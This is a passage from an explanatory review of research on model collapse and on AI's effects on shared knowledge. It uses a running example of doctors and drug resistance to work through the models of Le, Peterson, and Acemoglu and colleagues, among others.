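| Yes | Strong | Journalism, fiction, scientific research | Half use AI, half do the work | 2.50 and 2.25 |

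Medical diagnosis counts as weak collapse because the AI helps a doctor decide and produces little public text. Baumann and colleagues warn that this may change as AI output gets into health records. The village doctor's leaflet is another example of AI output getting into written material.

Weak collapse can do more damage than strong collapse on tasks people already did. Suppose quality falls by 0.9 when everybody uses AI, while each person still saves 0.5 in effort. That drop isn't enough to make anyone go back to human work, so everyone uses AI and gets 2.1, less than the 2.25 under strong collapse. A steeper decline hurts less because it drives people back to doing the work themselves. The damage is greatest when AI has become clearly worse but is still just good enough for each person to prefer it.

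Tasks can also affect each other through habit. Baumann and colleagues model people who split their time between "busy-work", which nobody would do without AI, and "poetry", which people would do anyway and which suffers from strong collapse. If people only do "poetry", AI lowers the average payoff by 0.12 with the costs chosen for this case. If they spend half their time on each task and habit makes them work the same way on both, AI lowers the average by 0.65. If they can choose how to work on each task separately, AI raises the average by 0.34.

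The comparison that makes habit look very damaging is partly unfair to AI, because it assumes that people without AI follow the same habit. They therefore do busy-work by hand that they would otherwise skip, and skipping it would leave them collectively worse off. This raises the payoff without AI from 1.0 to 1.6, which explains more than half of the gap between the two results. The assumption seems unrealistic, since probably few people transcribe their meetings because they are used to writing poems.

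### Does AI get worse as more people use it?

The losses all depend on AI quality falling with use, which Baumann and colleagues assume rather than derive. When they set *m* to zero, AI never lowers the average payoff. They base the assumption on experiments in which researchers trained models on the output of earlier ones, and on studies that found AI text in Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers. The experiments make some decline plausible, but we can't tell from them how steep it would be for the systems people use.

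Le gives reasons to expect something milder. Earlier researchers found that models don't collapse if developers keep adding new text to the original human data instead of replacing it, and in Le's own small language models, any share of fresh text stopped the decline. AI companies still have the human text they collected before chatbots became common. But the decline stops at a lower level when the share of fresh text is smaller, and that share shrinks as more people rely on AI, so some loss of quality with use seems likely. Old text also contains nothing about later changes. These findings make a small *m* more plausible than a large one, but give little reason to set it to zero.

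Whether AI makes people better or worse off then depends on how good AI work would be if everyone used it. Human work in the example has a quality of 4.5. If AI quality stays above 4.0, people are better off with AI. If it ends up between 3.5 and 4.0, everyone uses AI and is worse off. If it would fall below 3.5, Theorem 1 applies. Baumann and colleagues also assume that AI work is never better than human work, but everyone gains at a task where it is better and stays better.

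AI systems have improved while their use has grown, because developers kept finding better designs and training methods. The systems might have improved even more with less AI output in their training data, so this doesn't refute the assumption. But it makes the model unsuitable for forecasting, because use is the only thing in the model that affects quality. Baumann and colleagues think existing studies probably understate the danger, because early effects may be subtle and add up over time. That is possible, but almost any observation made so far would be consistent with it.

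### Who gains when learning costs differ

The strict paradox does not hold when some people find testing harder than others, as the earlier example with testing costs from 0 to 0.6 showed. Le also worked out that case with AI systems writing 30% of the text.

The AI's accuracy settles at 81%. People whose cost of finding out for themselves is below 0.19, a little under a third of the population, get more from finding out than from asking the AI, so they keep doing so and supply fresh text. Everyone else asks the AI. The average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI. A doctor with a laboratory next door and a cost of 0.1 gets 0.90 either way, while a doctor with a cost of 0.5 now gets 0.81 instead of 0.50.

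This works because the people who test would do worse if they switched to an AI that is wrong 19% of the time. The AI's accuracy now depends on the testing cost of the person for whom a test is only just worthwhile, and that cost is well below the average. AI-written text also becomes harmful in a way it wasn't when everyone had the same cost. If AI systems write 60% of the text, accuracy falls to 76% and the average payoff falls to 0.81.

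Testing is clearly harder for some people than for others, so this seems to me the most realistic of the three answers for a question like which antibiotic works. But it assumes that the same answer is true for everyone. The people who find testing hardest often live far from a laboratory, and that distance may also make their conditions different. In the earlier example, the valley had its own resistant bacteria. If nobody in the valley tests, the AI's 81% accuracy applies only to the city, and the valley's doctors, who should gain most from the AI, may get answers that don't fit their patients.

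The gains could also reach more people than Le's model suggests. The model assumes that each person finds every subject equally hard to learn about. In practice, a doctor can easily find out about infections but not about tax law, and the reverse is true for an accountant. If everyone writes new text about what they know best and asks the AI about the rest, nearly everyone gains.

Unequal costs also weaken a conclusion from the collaboration game. Baumann and colleagues argue that a stable mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm because, with equal costs, it can arise only once AI has worsened enough to lose its advantage. With unequal costs, a mixture may just mean that the people who find the work hardest have stopped doing it, as in Le's case, where everyone who stops is better off.

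Unequal costs don't remove the harm when partners share the results. Suppose the cost of human work in the example ranges evenly from 1.75 to 2.25 instead of being 2 for everybody. Half the population still uses AI, and the average loss shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.19. The people with the highest costs break even and everybody else loses. For AI to raise the average here, its users would have to save more than twice as much effort, on average, as the person who is undecided between AI and human work. Unequal costs allow some people to gain in Le's model because nobody there is affected by a partner's mistakes.

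### An AI that finds what people miss

In all of these cases, the AI has no source of knowledge except people. *Propagation and preservation* starts from a different premise.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* simulates 20 generations of 20 agents who can use either a short-sighted strategy or a better one that is hard to discover. The agents that represent people get ten tries each and attempt the better strategy in 1% of them, so about nine in ten would never try it on their own. Five machines join the first generation, and the simulation varies how widely they can search. It then counts how many people in the last generation use the better strategy, which has to pass from one generation to the next by social learning.

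Under this premise, what people can find out alone is the wrong baseline, as it was for survival in the Arctic. A machine's discovery could raise the payoff of everyone who learns it, including those who would otherwise have worked things out for themselves. How long the gain lasts depends on the subject. A better way of solving a fixed problem stays useful as long as people remember it, but the right antibiotic can change when the bacteria do, and a person or machine then has to run the test again.

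## Two ways copying loses knowledge: forgetting and going out of date

A population can lose a finding that is still true because nobody passes it on, or it can keep repeating one that has stopped being true. Rogers' model covers only the second kind of loss, since its copies are perfect and fail only when the world changes. Real copies are also incomplete. If a treatment guide leaves out a rare infection, doctors who rely on it lose the knowledge of which drug treats that infection, even though the drug would still work.

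Le argues that research on model collapse has treated these two losses as one, and tries to measure each separately. Old text can restore what a model has forgotten, but correcting what has gone out of date takes new observations.

### Forgetting in a world that stays the same

Lossy copying loses some of what was known, the rare parts first, even when the world hasn't changed. Le takes the idea from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who used it in 2004 to explain how small populations lose skills. In Henrich's model, everybody copies the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most copies fall short, but a few surpass the original. If each learner has a 1% chance of surpassing the teacher, the chance that at least one does is 63% among 100 learners but only 10% among ten. The larger group therefore has a good chance of keeping the skill, while in the smaller group it declines until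 nobody has it.

With text, the loss comes from chance, because a language model picks words at random using the probabilities it learned in training. If a word appears once in a training text of 30,000 words, and a model with exactly the right word frequencies writes another 30,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the new text won't contain that word. For a word that appears ten times, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. Once a word is missing, it can't return until somebody writes it again. Harmless gene variants disappear from small populations in the same way, which geneticists call neutral drift. Fresh data can restore lost words, just as migrants can bring lost variants back into a population.

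### One equation for both losses

Le's equation follows one item of knowledge, such as a word or a fact, through a series of models, each of which learns partly from the output of the one before. It has three parameters:

- *φ* is the chance that the fresh data in the training text supply the item.
- *σ* is the chance that the copied text passes the item on, if the previous model had it.
- *u* is the chance that the fact changes between one model and the next.

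If *q* is the share of items that a model has right, the share for the next model is

*q*<sub>next</sub> = *φ* + (1 − *φ*)*σ*(1 − *u*)*q*,

and in the long run it settles at

*q*\* = *φ* / (1 − (1 − *φ*)*σ*(1 − *u*)).

The chance *φ* differs from *f*, the fresh share of the text, because it also depends on how often people use a word. If 30% of a 30,000-word training text is fresh, it has 9,000 fresh words. A word used once in 1,000 words is almost certain to be among them. A word used once in 10,000 words has a 59% chance, and one used once in 100,000 has a 9% chance. The same amount of fresh text therefore protects common knowledge much better than rare knowledge.

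Now let *φ* be 0.3. If copies lose a tenth of what they should pass on and the world never changes, then *σ* = 0.9, *u* = 0, and *q*\* = 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.81. If copies are perfect and a tenth of facts change between models, then *σ* = 1, *u* = 0.1, and *q*\* is again 0.81. A second equation of Le's gives the share *z* of items for which the model has an outdated value:

*z*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *φ*)*σ*(*uq* + *z*).

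The table adds the long-run value of *z*, and a third case with both losses.

| Copies | World | Right | Out of date | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose a tenth | Fixed | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| Perfect | A tenth changes | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Lose a tenth | A tenth changes | 69% | 12% | 19% |

The first two rows get the same score, but a doctor would much prefer the first. If the guide has nothing on an infection, the doctor at least knows to send a sample to the laboratory. If it recommends a drug that no longer works, the doctor has no reason to test.

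Lossy copying also brings back Rogers' paradox in a world that never changes, where perfect copying would have avoided it. Le shows that some people then have to keep finding things out to replace what copying loses.

### Words that disappear

Le first tested the fixed world, using text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The main experiment used trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and are simple enough for Le to count what they have learned. Each model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks. A set share came directly from the book, and the previous model wrote the rest. After 12 generations, Le compared the number of the book's rarer words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) still in the training text with the number at the start. The table gives averages over five runs for Darwin. Perplexity measures how badly a model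 predicts human text, so higher is worse.

| Fresh data | Rare-word coverage | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 0.86 | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 1.00 | 1.3 times |

Without fresh data, the last models wrote strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept". Any fresh data stopped the decline. Neutral drift predicted coverage to within 0.03 at every generation, even though Le did not fit it to the results, so chance omissions explain almost all of the loss of rare words in these models. The last row shows that a model can keep every word and still end up worse than it started, because AI text dilutes the original.

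Drift was a less accurate predictor for OPT-125m, a small language model that Meta had already trained on a large body of text. After ten generations of further training on only its own output, the model kept 59% of the rare words, while drift predicted 33%. Every generation started again from Meta's original weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Le concludes that these weights held words that copying could not remove.

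Le also tested what happens when the topic of the text changes, by sliding a window through the two books. With 30% fresh data, coverage of the current rare words fell from 0.81 to 0.70 when the window moved to entirely new text at every generation. The models lacked the new words, but nothing they had copied became false. New topics are therefore a different problem from changed facts, because only changed facts make copies out of date.

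### Facts that change

To study facts that change, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Sentences such as "X lives in Y" gave each person's correct city. Some people appeared in hundreds of these sentences and others in about one. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability *u*. OPT-125m then learned from a mix of fresh sentences and sentences written by the previous model.

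Le compared two ways of making the next model. "Restart" models began each time from Meta's original weights, and "inherit" models continued from the weights of the model before. An answer counted as stale if it named a city where the person used to live. These are the results with 30% fresh data, averaged over generations 6 to 10 and three runs:

| Chance that a person moves | Restart: right | Restart: stale | Inherit: right | Inherit: stale | All data fresh: right |
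|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

The restart models lost most of their knowledge through forgetting. Even when nobody moved, they were right about 19% of people, compared with 55% for models that learned only from fresh sentences. They did somewhat worse when people moved. The inherit models kept what they had learned before and added to it, so when nobody moved, they did even better than the models that learned only from fresh sentences. But they also kept old addresses, and as people moved more often, they lost accuracy about four times as fast as the restart models.

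Le's equations account for this pattern. With *φ* = 0.3 and a tenth of facts changing, perfect copies leave 19% of answers out of date. If copies pass on only half of what they should, the figure is about 2%, because most old facts disappear before they can mislead anyone. So as models forget less, outdated answers become a bigger problem.

Inheriting did not always help when the facts stayed the same. When Le used summaries of research papers from 2023 to 2026 instead of invented facts, the inherit models became worse at predicting rare words than the restart models, and they were still getting worse after ten generations. Repeated training had gradually overwritten the broad knowledge in Meta's weights, whereas the restart models began from those weights each time.

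Gaps and false answers are also less distinct in a language model than in the equations. Le always took the most probable of the 50 cities as the answer, so a model that had forgotten somebody still named a city, usually a wrong one. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a forgotten infection may also get a guess. But forgotten facts probably produce more scattered errors, whereas a stale fact gives everybody the same wrong answer, which older documents will seem to confirm.

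Le measured *φ* and *σ* in the fixed world and used them to predict results in the changing one. For restart models, the predictions were off by less than 0.03 on average for all but the most frequently mentioned people. They failed for those people, whose cities the models hardly forgot, and for inherit models, where new facts overwrite old ones directly. Le's models have at most 125 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and many of the results come from only three to five runs. The invented facts are also unrealistically simple, since each person has only one, all of them change at the same rate, and none gives a clue to another.

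### Filters that prefer the typical

AI developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, often by keeping text that resembles what they already have. Le points out that such filters work like conformist copying, a term from cultural evolution for copying the most common behaviour disproportionately often. If 60% of doctors prescribe drug B, someone who copies a random doctor picks B 60% of the time, while a conformist might pick it 80% of the time. After enough rounds of conformist copying, every doctor prescribes B.

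To test this, Le had OPT-125m write twice as much text as the next generation needed and kept the half the model rated most probable. After ten generations, rare-word coverage was 0.05, compared with 0.57 when Le kept a random half. The text had 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 for the random half. Keeping a random half did no more damage than not filtering, so the harm came from selecting probable text.

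Favouring rare words instead did not solve the problem. When Le's filter did this in the trigram experiment on Darwin, coverage was 0.56 instead of 0.20, but perplexity rose to 12.3 times its starting value instead of 7.7 times, because the filter kept rare mistakes along with rare words. Neither rarity nor typicality alone can separate mistakes from valuable rare text. The first report that a drug has stopped working is an unusual text, so a filter that prefers typical text is likely to discard it along with the mistakes. Telling them apart requires information from outside the text, such as a laboratory result. Le did not test a filter that used such information.

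### Does AI text make models collapse?

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original data, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has very little variety. They trained OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and trained the next model on those continuations. Performance got worse over the generations, but only slightly if they kept 10% of the original text.

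Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments throw away the old data after each round. Real data pile up. They trained series of small language models on children's stories and found that error rose when new AI text replaced the old text, but not when they added it to the old text. For a simple statistical model, they also proved the difference. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after *n* rounds it is *n* times the original. If data accumulate, the text from each round is a shrinking part of the whole, and the error is at most

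1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the original, however many rounds follow.

Early collapse can still happen when average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved the main differences between faces, but details such as glasses disappeared.

Accumulating data also protects much better against forgetting than against going out of date. Suppose ten equal batches of text recommend drug A, the bacteria change, and the next batch recommends only drug B. Only one text in eleven now recommends B, and it would take nine more batches like the last one for B to appear as often as A. Developers can reduce this problem by giving recent text more weight, but this partly replaces the old data again.

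The dispute continued partly because researchers meant different things by collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025; presented at a 2026 conference as *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse*) lists eight definitions found in 28 papers. Some concern how well a model predicts real data. One of these counts any increase in error as collapse, while another requires error to grow without limit. Others concern variety, lost rare cases or invented content, and one concerns how much a model gains from additional data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse.

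Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the worst outcomes develop very slowly. If chance omissions are the only cause, the number of rounds until only one possibility remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its variety. Taken literally, this means that developers could train trillions of models on today's public text before noticing that end state approaching. Rare items disappear much sooner. If 1,000 texts are split evenly between two drugs, one drug takes about 1,400 rounds on average to disappear, but a drug that appears in only one of the 1,000 has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect models to lose some rare knowledge without a catastrophic rise in average error, but say it is unclear how much and how fast.

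### How much outside data is enough?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026) found that, in a family of simple statistical models, surprisingly little outside data can prevent complete collapse. Applied to the earlier example, one such model has a single parameter, the share of texts that recommend drug B. In each round the model writes many texts, and the next model sets its share to match them. Without outside data, the share stays the same on average but drifts at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it remains. If B starts at 30%, it has a 30% chance of reaching 100% and a 70% chance of disappearing.

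Adding one outside text in each round prevents the share from getting stuck, however many texts the model writes itself. This is a weak guarantee, though news coverage such as Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* presented it as a simple fix. Jangjoo and colleagues also derive a formula for how the model's parameters vary in the long run, which shows how inaccurate such a model can be. Suppose that half of all outside texts recommend B. If the model gets one outside text per round, its share of B is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With ten per round, the share is within 11 percentage points of the true 50% about two-thirds of the time, and with 100, within 3.5 points. Rare views do worse. If one outside text in ten recommends B and the model gets one per round, B makes up less than 1% of the model's output almost half the time.

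Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks work under very different conditions from the models they analysed. Marsili suggests in a statement from ICTP, the Trieste physics institute where he works, that the method could also describe word of mouth and how culture passes between generations.

Other theoretical results depend heavily on the setting. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) finds that models can keep improving despite large amounts of AI text if enough good original content keeps arriving. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that one AI-generated item in 1,000 can be enough to stop larger training sets from improving a model. Both can be true, because a model that no longer improves with more data may still be good.

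### Models that learn from one another

Most of these studies follow a single model trained on its own output. But the web contains text from many models, and one model may have learned things that another hasn't. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, trained two copies of a small Llama model, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics, and both on a shared set of books. In each of 15 rounds, half of the training data was original and half was text that the two models had generated.

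The science model's error on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's error on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Neither got noticeably worse at its own subject. Each model had in effect received the other's human-written data second-hand, which helps the first time. But their answers also became more alike, with similarity on science questions rising from 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the models trained only on their original data, both got worse at the other's subject. When they trained only on AI text, the mathematics model's error in its own subject rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

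Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out when models that learn from one another collapse. A model stays accurate if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, such as human data, even through several other models. If one of its sources learns only from itself, the model collapses too, even if its other sources are sound. In this theory, a medical chatbot that learns from a treatment guide would still collapse if it also learned from a second chatbot that had trained for years on nothing but its own answers.

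The theory assumes that models take in all their sources without filtering, which real developers wouldn't do. It also assumes that the truth never changes. A treatment guide that nobody updates counts as a stable source, so a network built on it would be safe from forgetting even if all its models recommended a drug that had stopped working.

### What is known about the models people use

No public evidence shows that a leading commercial model has collapsed. Saachin Bhatt, who runs an AI consultancy, told Techopedia that there is no credible sign that AI text has degraded GPT, Gemini, Claude or Llama. This is one consultant's opinion, and outsiders have little to check it against. Vu and colleagues found that companies' reports on models released after 2023 mostly leave out what the training data contained.

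Companies can avoid the conditions of the worst experiments in several ways. They keep their older human text and, as Tom's Guide reports, pay for new human data and licences from publishers. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew in 2025, no leading company had trained a new model from the weights of its predecessor, so the high rates of stale answers that Le found in models trained this way may not apply to commercial ones. A developer who favours well-connected sites would also collect less AI text than the overall figures suggest. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that about four-fifths of the increase in AI text came from sites with few links to well-connected ones, and that the most central sites were the least likely to have it.

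That is less reassuring for knowledge found only on obscure sites. In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that collapse will first affect communities with little text online, because AI output can more easily swamp a small amount of human writing. Filters might make this worse by mistaking uncommon but authentic language for errors. Jarvis and colleagues agree with Schaeffer and colleagues that the most dramatic results often come from unrealistic experiments, and both groups expect damage to the rare parts of the data. They disagree mainly about how alarming the term "model collapse" should sound.

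Average test scores could easily hide this kind of damage. If a language makes up 0.1% of the test text and a model's error on it doubles, the model's average error rises by only about 0.1%, and a slight improvement in English would offset the increase.

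## Narrower beliefs and shifted beliefs: what one shared AI does to a consensus

Even if a model never gets worse, people who all rely on it may come to believe a narrower range of things, or their beliefs may all shift away from the evidence. Suppose the true share of local infections that resist drug A is 20%, and five doctors estimate it at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If they consult an AI and their estimates end up between 18% and 22%, the spread has shrunk but the centre is still right. If every estimate instead rises by ten points, the spread is unchanged but the centre moves to 30%.

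A smaller spread of beliefs around the truth is an improvement when a question has one right answer, but a loss when there is a range of answers to know, such as all the infections that can cause a fever.

Two models separate narrowing beliefs from shifting them almost completely. In Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024; published in *AI & Society* in 2025), AI narrows what people know without moving the average. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people end up in full agreement with or without AI, so AI can change only what they agree on.

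### An AI that answers from the middle

Peterson represents all the knowledge about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the two tails. In each round, 25 people choose between a sample from the whole curve, an AI sample from the middle that takes less effort to get, and no sample. The full sample stands for something like reading a book, and the AI sample for reading a two-paragraph summary of it. In the default version, AI samples stay within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, which leaves out over 40% of the curve. This cuts both tails equally, so the average doesn't change.

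Public knowledge in the model is a curve fitted to the latest 100 samples, whether they came from the AI or not. Peterson measures how far it is from the true curve by the Hellinger distance *H*, where

*H*² = 1 − ∫ √(*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)) d*x*

and *p* and *q* are the two curves. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For scale, a curve cut down to its middle half is 0.54 away from the original.

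After nine generations of ten rounds each, public knowledge was 0.09 from the truth when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson describes the last two distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first, but 3.2 looks like a slip, since 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

Much of the damage comes from generational turnover. Each new generation takes what is publicly known to be all there is, so the AI answers from the middle of a distribution that has already narrowed. Without turnover, public knowledge loses part of its tails once and then stays stable. Peterson also suggests that the generations can represent a chain of AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that people edited with AI.

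People can also pass on a model's output in this chain. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. A detector of AI text would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. The village doctor's leaflet similarly repeated a model's advice in his own words.

Peterson calls the outcome "knowledge collapse". "Loss of the tails" is more exact, and it avoids confusion with a later model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which "knowledge collapse" means that shared knowledge vanishes altogether.

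### Would people go looking for what is missing?

Peterson's main objection to his own worry is that people, unlike models, can choose what they learn from. In the simulation, a person's reward depends on how far their sample moves public knowledge toward the truth, so a sample from the tails earns more as people neglect them. People see what each kind of sample earned in the last round and adjust their expectations. When they adjust quickly, public knowledge stays much closer to the truth, which can make up for a larger price cut. The AI also does very little harm if it covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean.

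The objection depends on people being rewarded for exactly what they add to public knowledge, an arrangement Peterson compares to a patent. A doctor who writes up a rare infection is closer to the unrewarded testers in Rogers' model than to an inventor with a patent, so people probably have less incentive to look for rare knowledge than in the simulation.

Language models can still supply rarer answers, but people also need to know roughly what to ask for. Peterson asked several models what philosophers say human well-being depends on, and measured how evenly the answers covered 2,693 thinkers and traditions, on a scale where 1 means that all appear equally often. Answers to the plain question scored 0.55. Asking for "diverse" philosophers hardly helped, but asking for philosophers from a named region, such as China or the Islamic world, raised the score to 0.86.

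### How people reach a consensus without AI

To study the centre of beliefs, Acemoglu and colleagues start from a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person's belief is a number, and in every round each person replaces it with a weighted average of the beliefs of people they listen to, possibly including their own:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *Tp*(*t*).

Here *p*(*t*) lists everyone's beliefs in round *t*, and *T* is a table of how much weight each person gives to each other person's belief. If every person can influence every other, even indirectly, and the averaging doesn't get stuck in a cycle, everybody ends up with the same belief.

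A consensus need not be the best belief. Suppose 200 hospital doctors and 100 village doctors each have one equally good piece of evidence about drug resistance, and the hospital doctors' estimates average 1 on some scale while the village doctors' average 0. Counting every doctor's evidence equally gives 0.667, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the efficient benchmark.

Now suppose any two doctors in the same group are five times as likely to talk as two doctors in different groups. Sociologists call this tendency homophily, and its value here is 5. Since the hospital group is larger and people mostly talk within their own group, a hospital doctor has 11 contacts for every 7 that a village doctor has. In this version of the model, influence is proportional to contacts, so the hospital doctors' share of it is

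(200 × 11) / (200 × 11 + 100 × 7) ≈ 0.759.

After one round, the average hospital doctor believes 0.909 and the average village doctor 0.286. They then move together until everyone believes 0.759. If the original estimates were 30% resistance in the hospitals and 15% in the villages, the doctors would all agree on 26.4%, slightly above the efficient answer of 25%.

### An AI that averages everyone

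Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI aggregator, a single source that averages people's beliefs and feeds the average back to them. Its training data in round *t* have the average

*m*(*t*) = Σ *α*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>i</sub>(*t*),

where the training weight *α*<sub>i</sub> is how much person *i*'s belief counts. The weights add up to 1. They may be unequal because some groups write more, for instance, or because developers adjust the data. The AI's answer *a* then changes according to

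*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρa*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*)*m*(*t*),

so a larger *ρ* means slower updating. Person *i* gives the AI's answer a weight *β*<sub>i</sub> and what other people say the rest:

*p*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = (1 − *β*<sub>i</sub>) Σ *T*<sub>ij</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) + *β*<sub>i</sub>*a*(*t*).

People still reach a consensus. The learning gap is its distance from the efficient benchmark, so the AI helps if it makes this gap smaller. Theorem 1 gives the consensus for any network:

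*p*\*\* = (*α* + *zT*)*p*(0) / (1 + *z***1**), where *z* = (1 − *ρ*)*α*(*I* − (*I* − *B*)*T*)<sup>−1</sup>.

*B* is a matrix with each person's reliance on the AI along its diagonal, *I* is the identity matrix, and **1** is a column of ones. The term *αp*(0) is the AI's first answer, which it bases on what people believed before they talked to anyone. The term *zTp*(0) adds what reaches the AI after one or more rounds of conversation.

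The formula becomes much simpler when there are two groups that rely on the AI equally. Let *α* now be the hospital group's total training weight. If every doctor gives the AI a weight of 0.2 and *ρ* is 0.5, the consensus is about

0.54 × 0.759 + 0.46 × *α*.

The first part is what the doctors would have agreed on without AI, and the second is the answer the AI would have given at the start. The table gives the consensus for three training weights and for groups that mix to different degrees. The efficient answer is 0.667 in every row.

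| Homophily | No AI | Hospital weight 0.9 | Hospital weight 2/3 | Hospital weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.778 | 0.698 | 0.607 |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.824 | 0.716 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 0.869 | 0.701 | 0.509 |

With homophily at 5, an AI that gets 90% of its training weight from hospital doctors moves the consensus from 0.759 to 0.824, further from the efficient answer. An AI that weights the groups by their size moves it to 0.716 instead, about halfway from 0.759 to the efficient answer. Any hospital weight between 0.36 and 0.76 improves the consensus, and a weight of 0.56 produces the efficient answer exactly. So an AI that learns from beliefs it has already influenced can still leave people better informed, even when its training data somewhat over-represent the larger group.

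In the resistance example, the consensus would be 26.4% without AI, 27.4% with the skewed AI and 25.7% with the representative one. The AI can shift the consensus much further if the groups' initial evidence differs more.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a strong bias toward the majority always makes matters worse, and that the harm grows as the groups separate. If the majority is *r* times the size of the minority, this happens whenever the majority's training weight exceeds *r*²/(*r*² + 1), which is 0.8 here because *r* is 2. The effect of giving the minority extra weight depends on homophily. A hospital weight of 0.4 helps when homophily is 5, because it offsets the hospitals' excess influence. When homophily is 2, the hospitals have little excess influence, so the same weight overcorrects. When it is 20, the groups barely talk to each other, and the AI's own bias dominates.

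An AI can also move the centre of opinion without learning from people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a fixed AI that rewrites the opinions people send one another. In this model, the direction of the AI's bias affects where people's opinions settle.

### Why updating speed matters

Developers do not know exactly who talks to whom, or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any training weights would help across a range of situations. They prove in Theorem 2 that the answer depends on whether *ρ* is above a threshold, which is 0.5 or higher in their proof. Some range of weights helps in every situation if *ρ* is above the threshold, but none does if *ρ* is below it and the AI updates quickly.

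The example with homophily at 5 shows the difficulty when *ρ* is 0.5. If the hospital doctors hardly use the AI, it helps only when their training weight is below about 0.54. If they rely on it almost completely while the village doctors hardly use it, it helps only when the hospital doctors' weight is above about 0.61. No weight meets both conditions. When *ρ* is 0.9, the weight must be below 0.69 in the first case and above 0.58 in the second, so a weight of 2/3 helps however much each group relies on the AI.

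Slow updating helps because it gives more weight to the AI's first answer, which came from people's own evidence before the larger group's conversations had amplified that group's view. But an unrepresentative first answer is harmful, and slow updating gives it more weight too. With a hospital weight of 0.9, raising *ρ* from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the consensus from 0.824 to 0.865, further from the truth. In a changing world, early evidence also goes out of date, so the best updating speed there is a separate question.

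Theorem 2 sets a very demanding standard. The weights have to work for every level of reliance between none and total, and the highest homophily in the range must be more than 20 times the ratio of the groups' sizes. For the doctors, that means two in the same group would be over 40 times as likely to talk as two in different groups. Developers usually know more than the theorem assumes. If they knew that homophily was 5 and each group gave the AI between 10% and 30% of its trust, any hospital weight from 0.45 to 0.69 would help, even with *ρ* at 0.5. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a single setting for all societies, but a weaker reason to expect that AI will usually mislead any particular society.

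### One AI for everything, or one per subject

Before AI, people had aggregators such as local newspapers and professional associations, most of which covered a particular place or subject. Acemoglu and colleagues compare one global aggregator with two local ones on two subjects. Suppose hospital doctors have first-hand evidence about surgical infections, and village doctors have it about tick bites. The right answer on each subject is 1, and people without evidence start at 0. Each local aggregator learns only from the group with evidence on its subject, and that group relies on it more than the other group does.

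With the same groups and no aggregator, the consensus is 0.759 on surgical infections and 0.241 on tick bites. Local aggregators with *ρ* at 0.5 raise these to 0.880 and 0.560 if the informed group gives each aggregator a weight of 0.3 and the other group gives each a weight of 0.1. This fits the paper's Proposition 4, that local aggregators improve learning on both subjects.

A global aggregator with one set of training weights can't achieve this. Giving the hospitals more weight improves the answer on surgery but worsens the one on tick bites by the same amount, so the two errors always add up to 1. With local aggregators they add up to less than 1, so switching to a global one must worsen the answer on at least one subject (Theorem 3).

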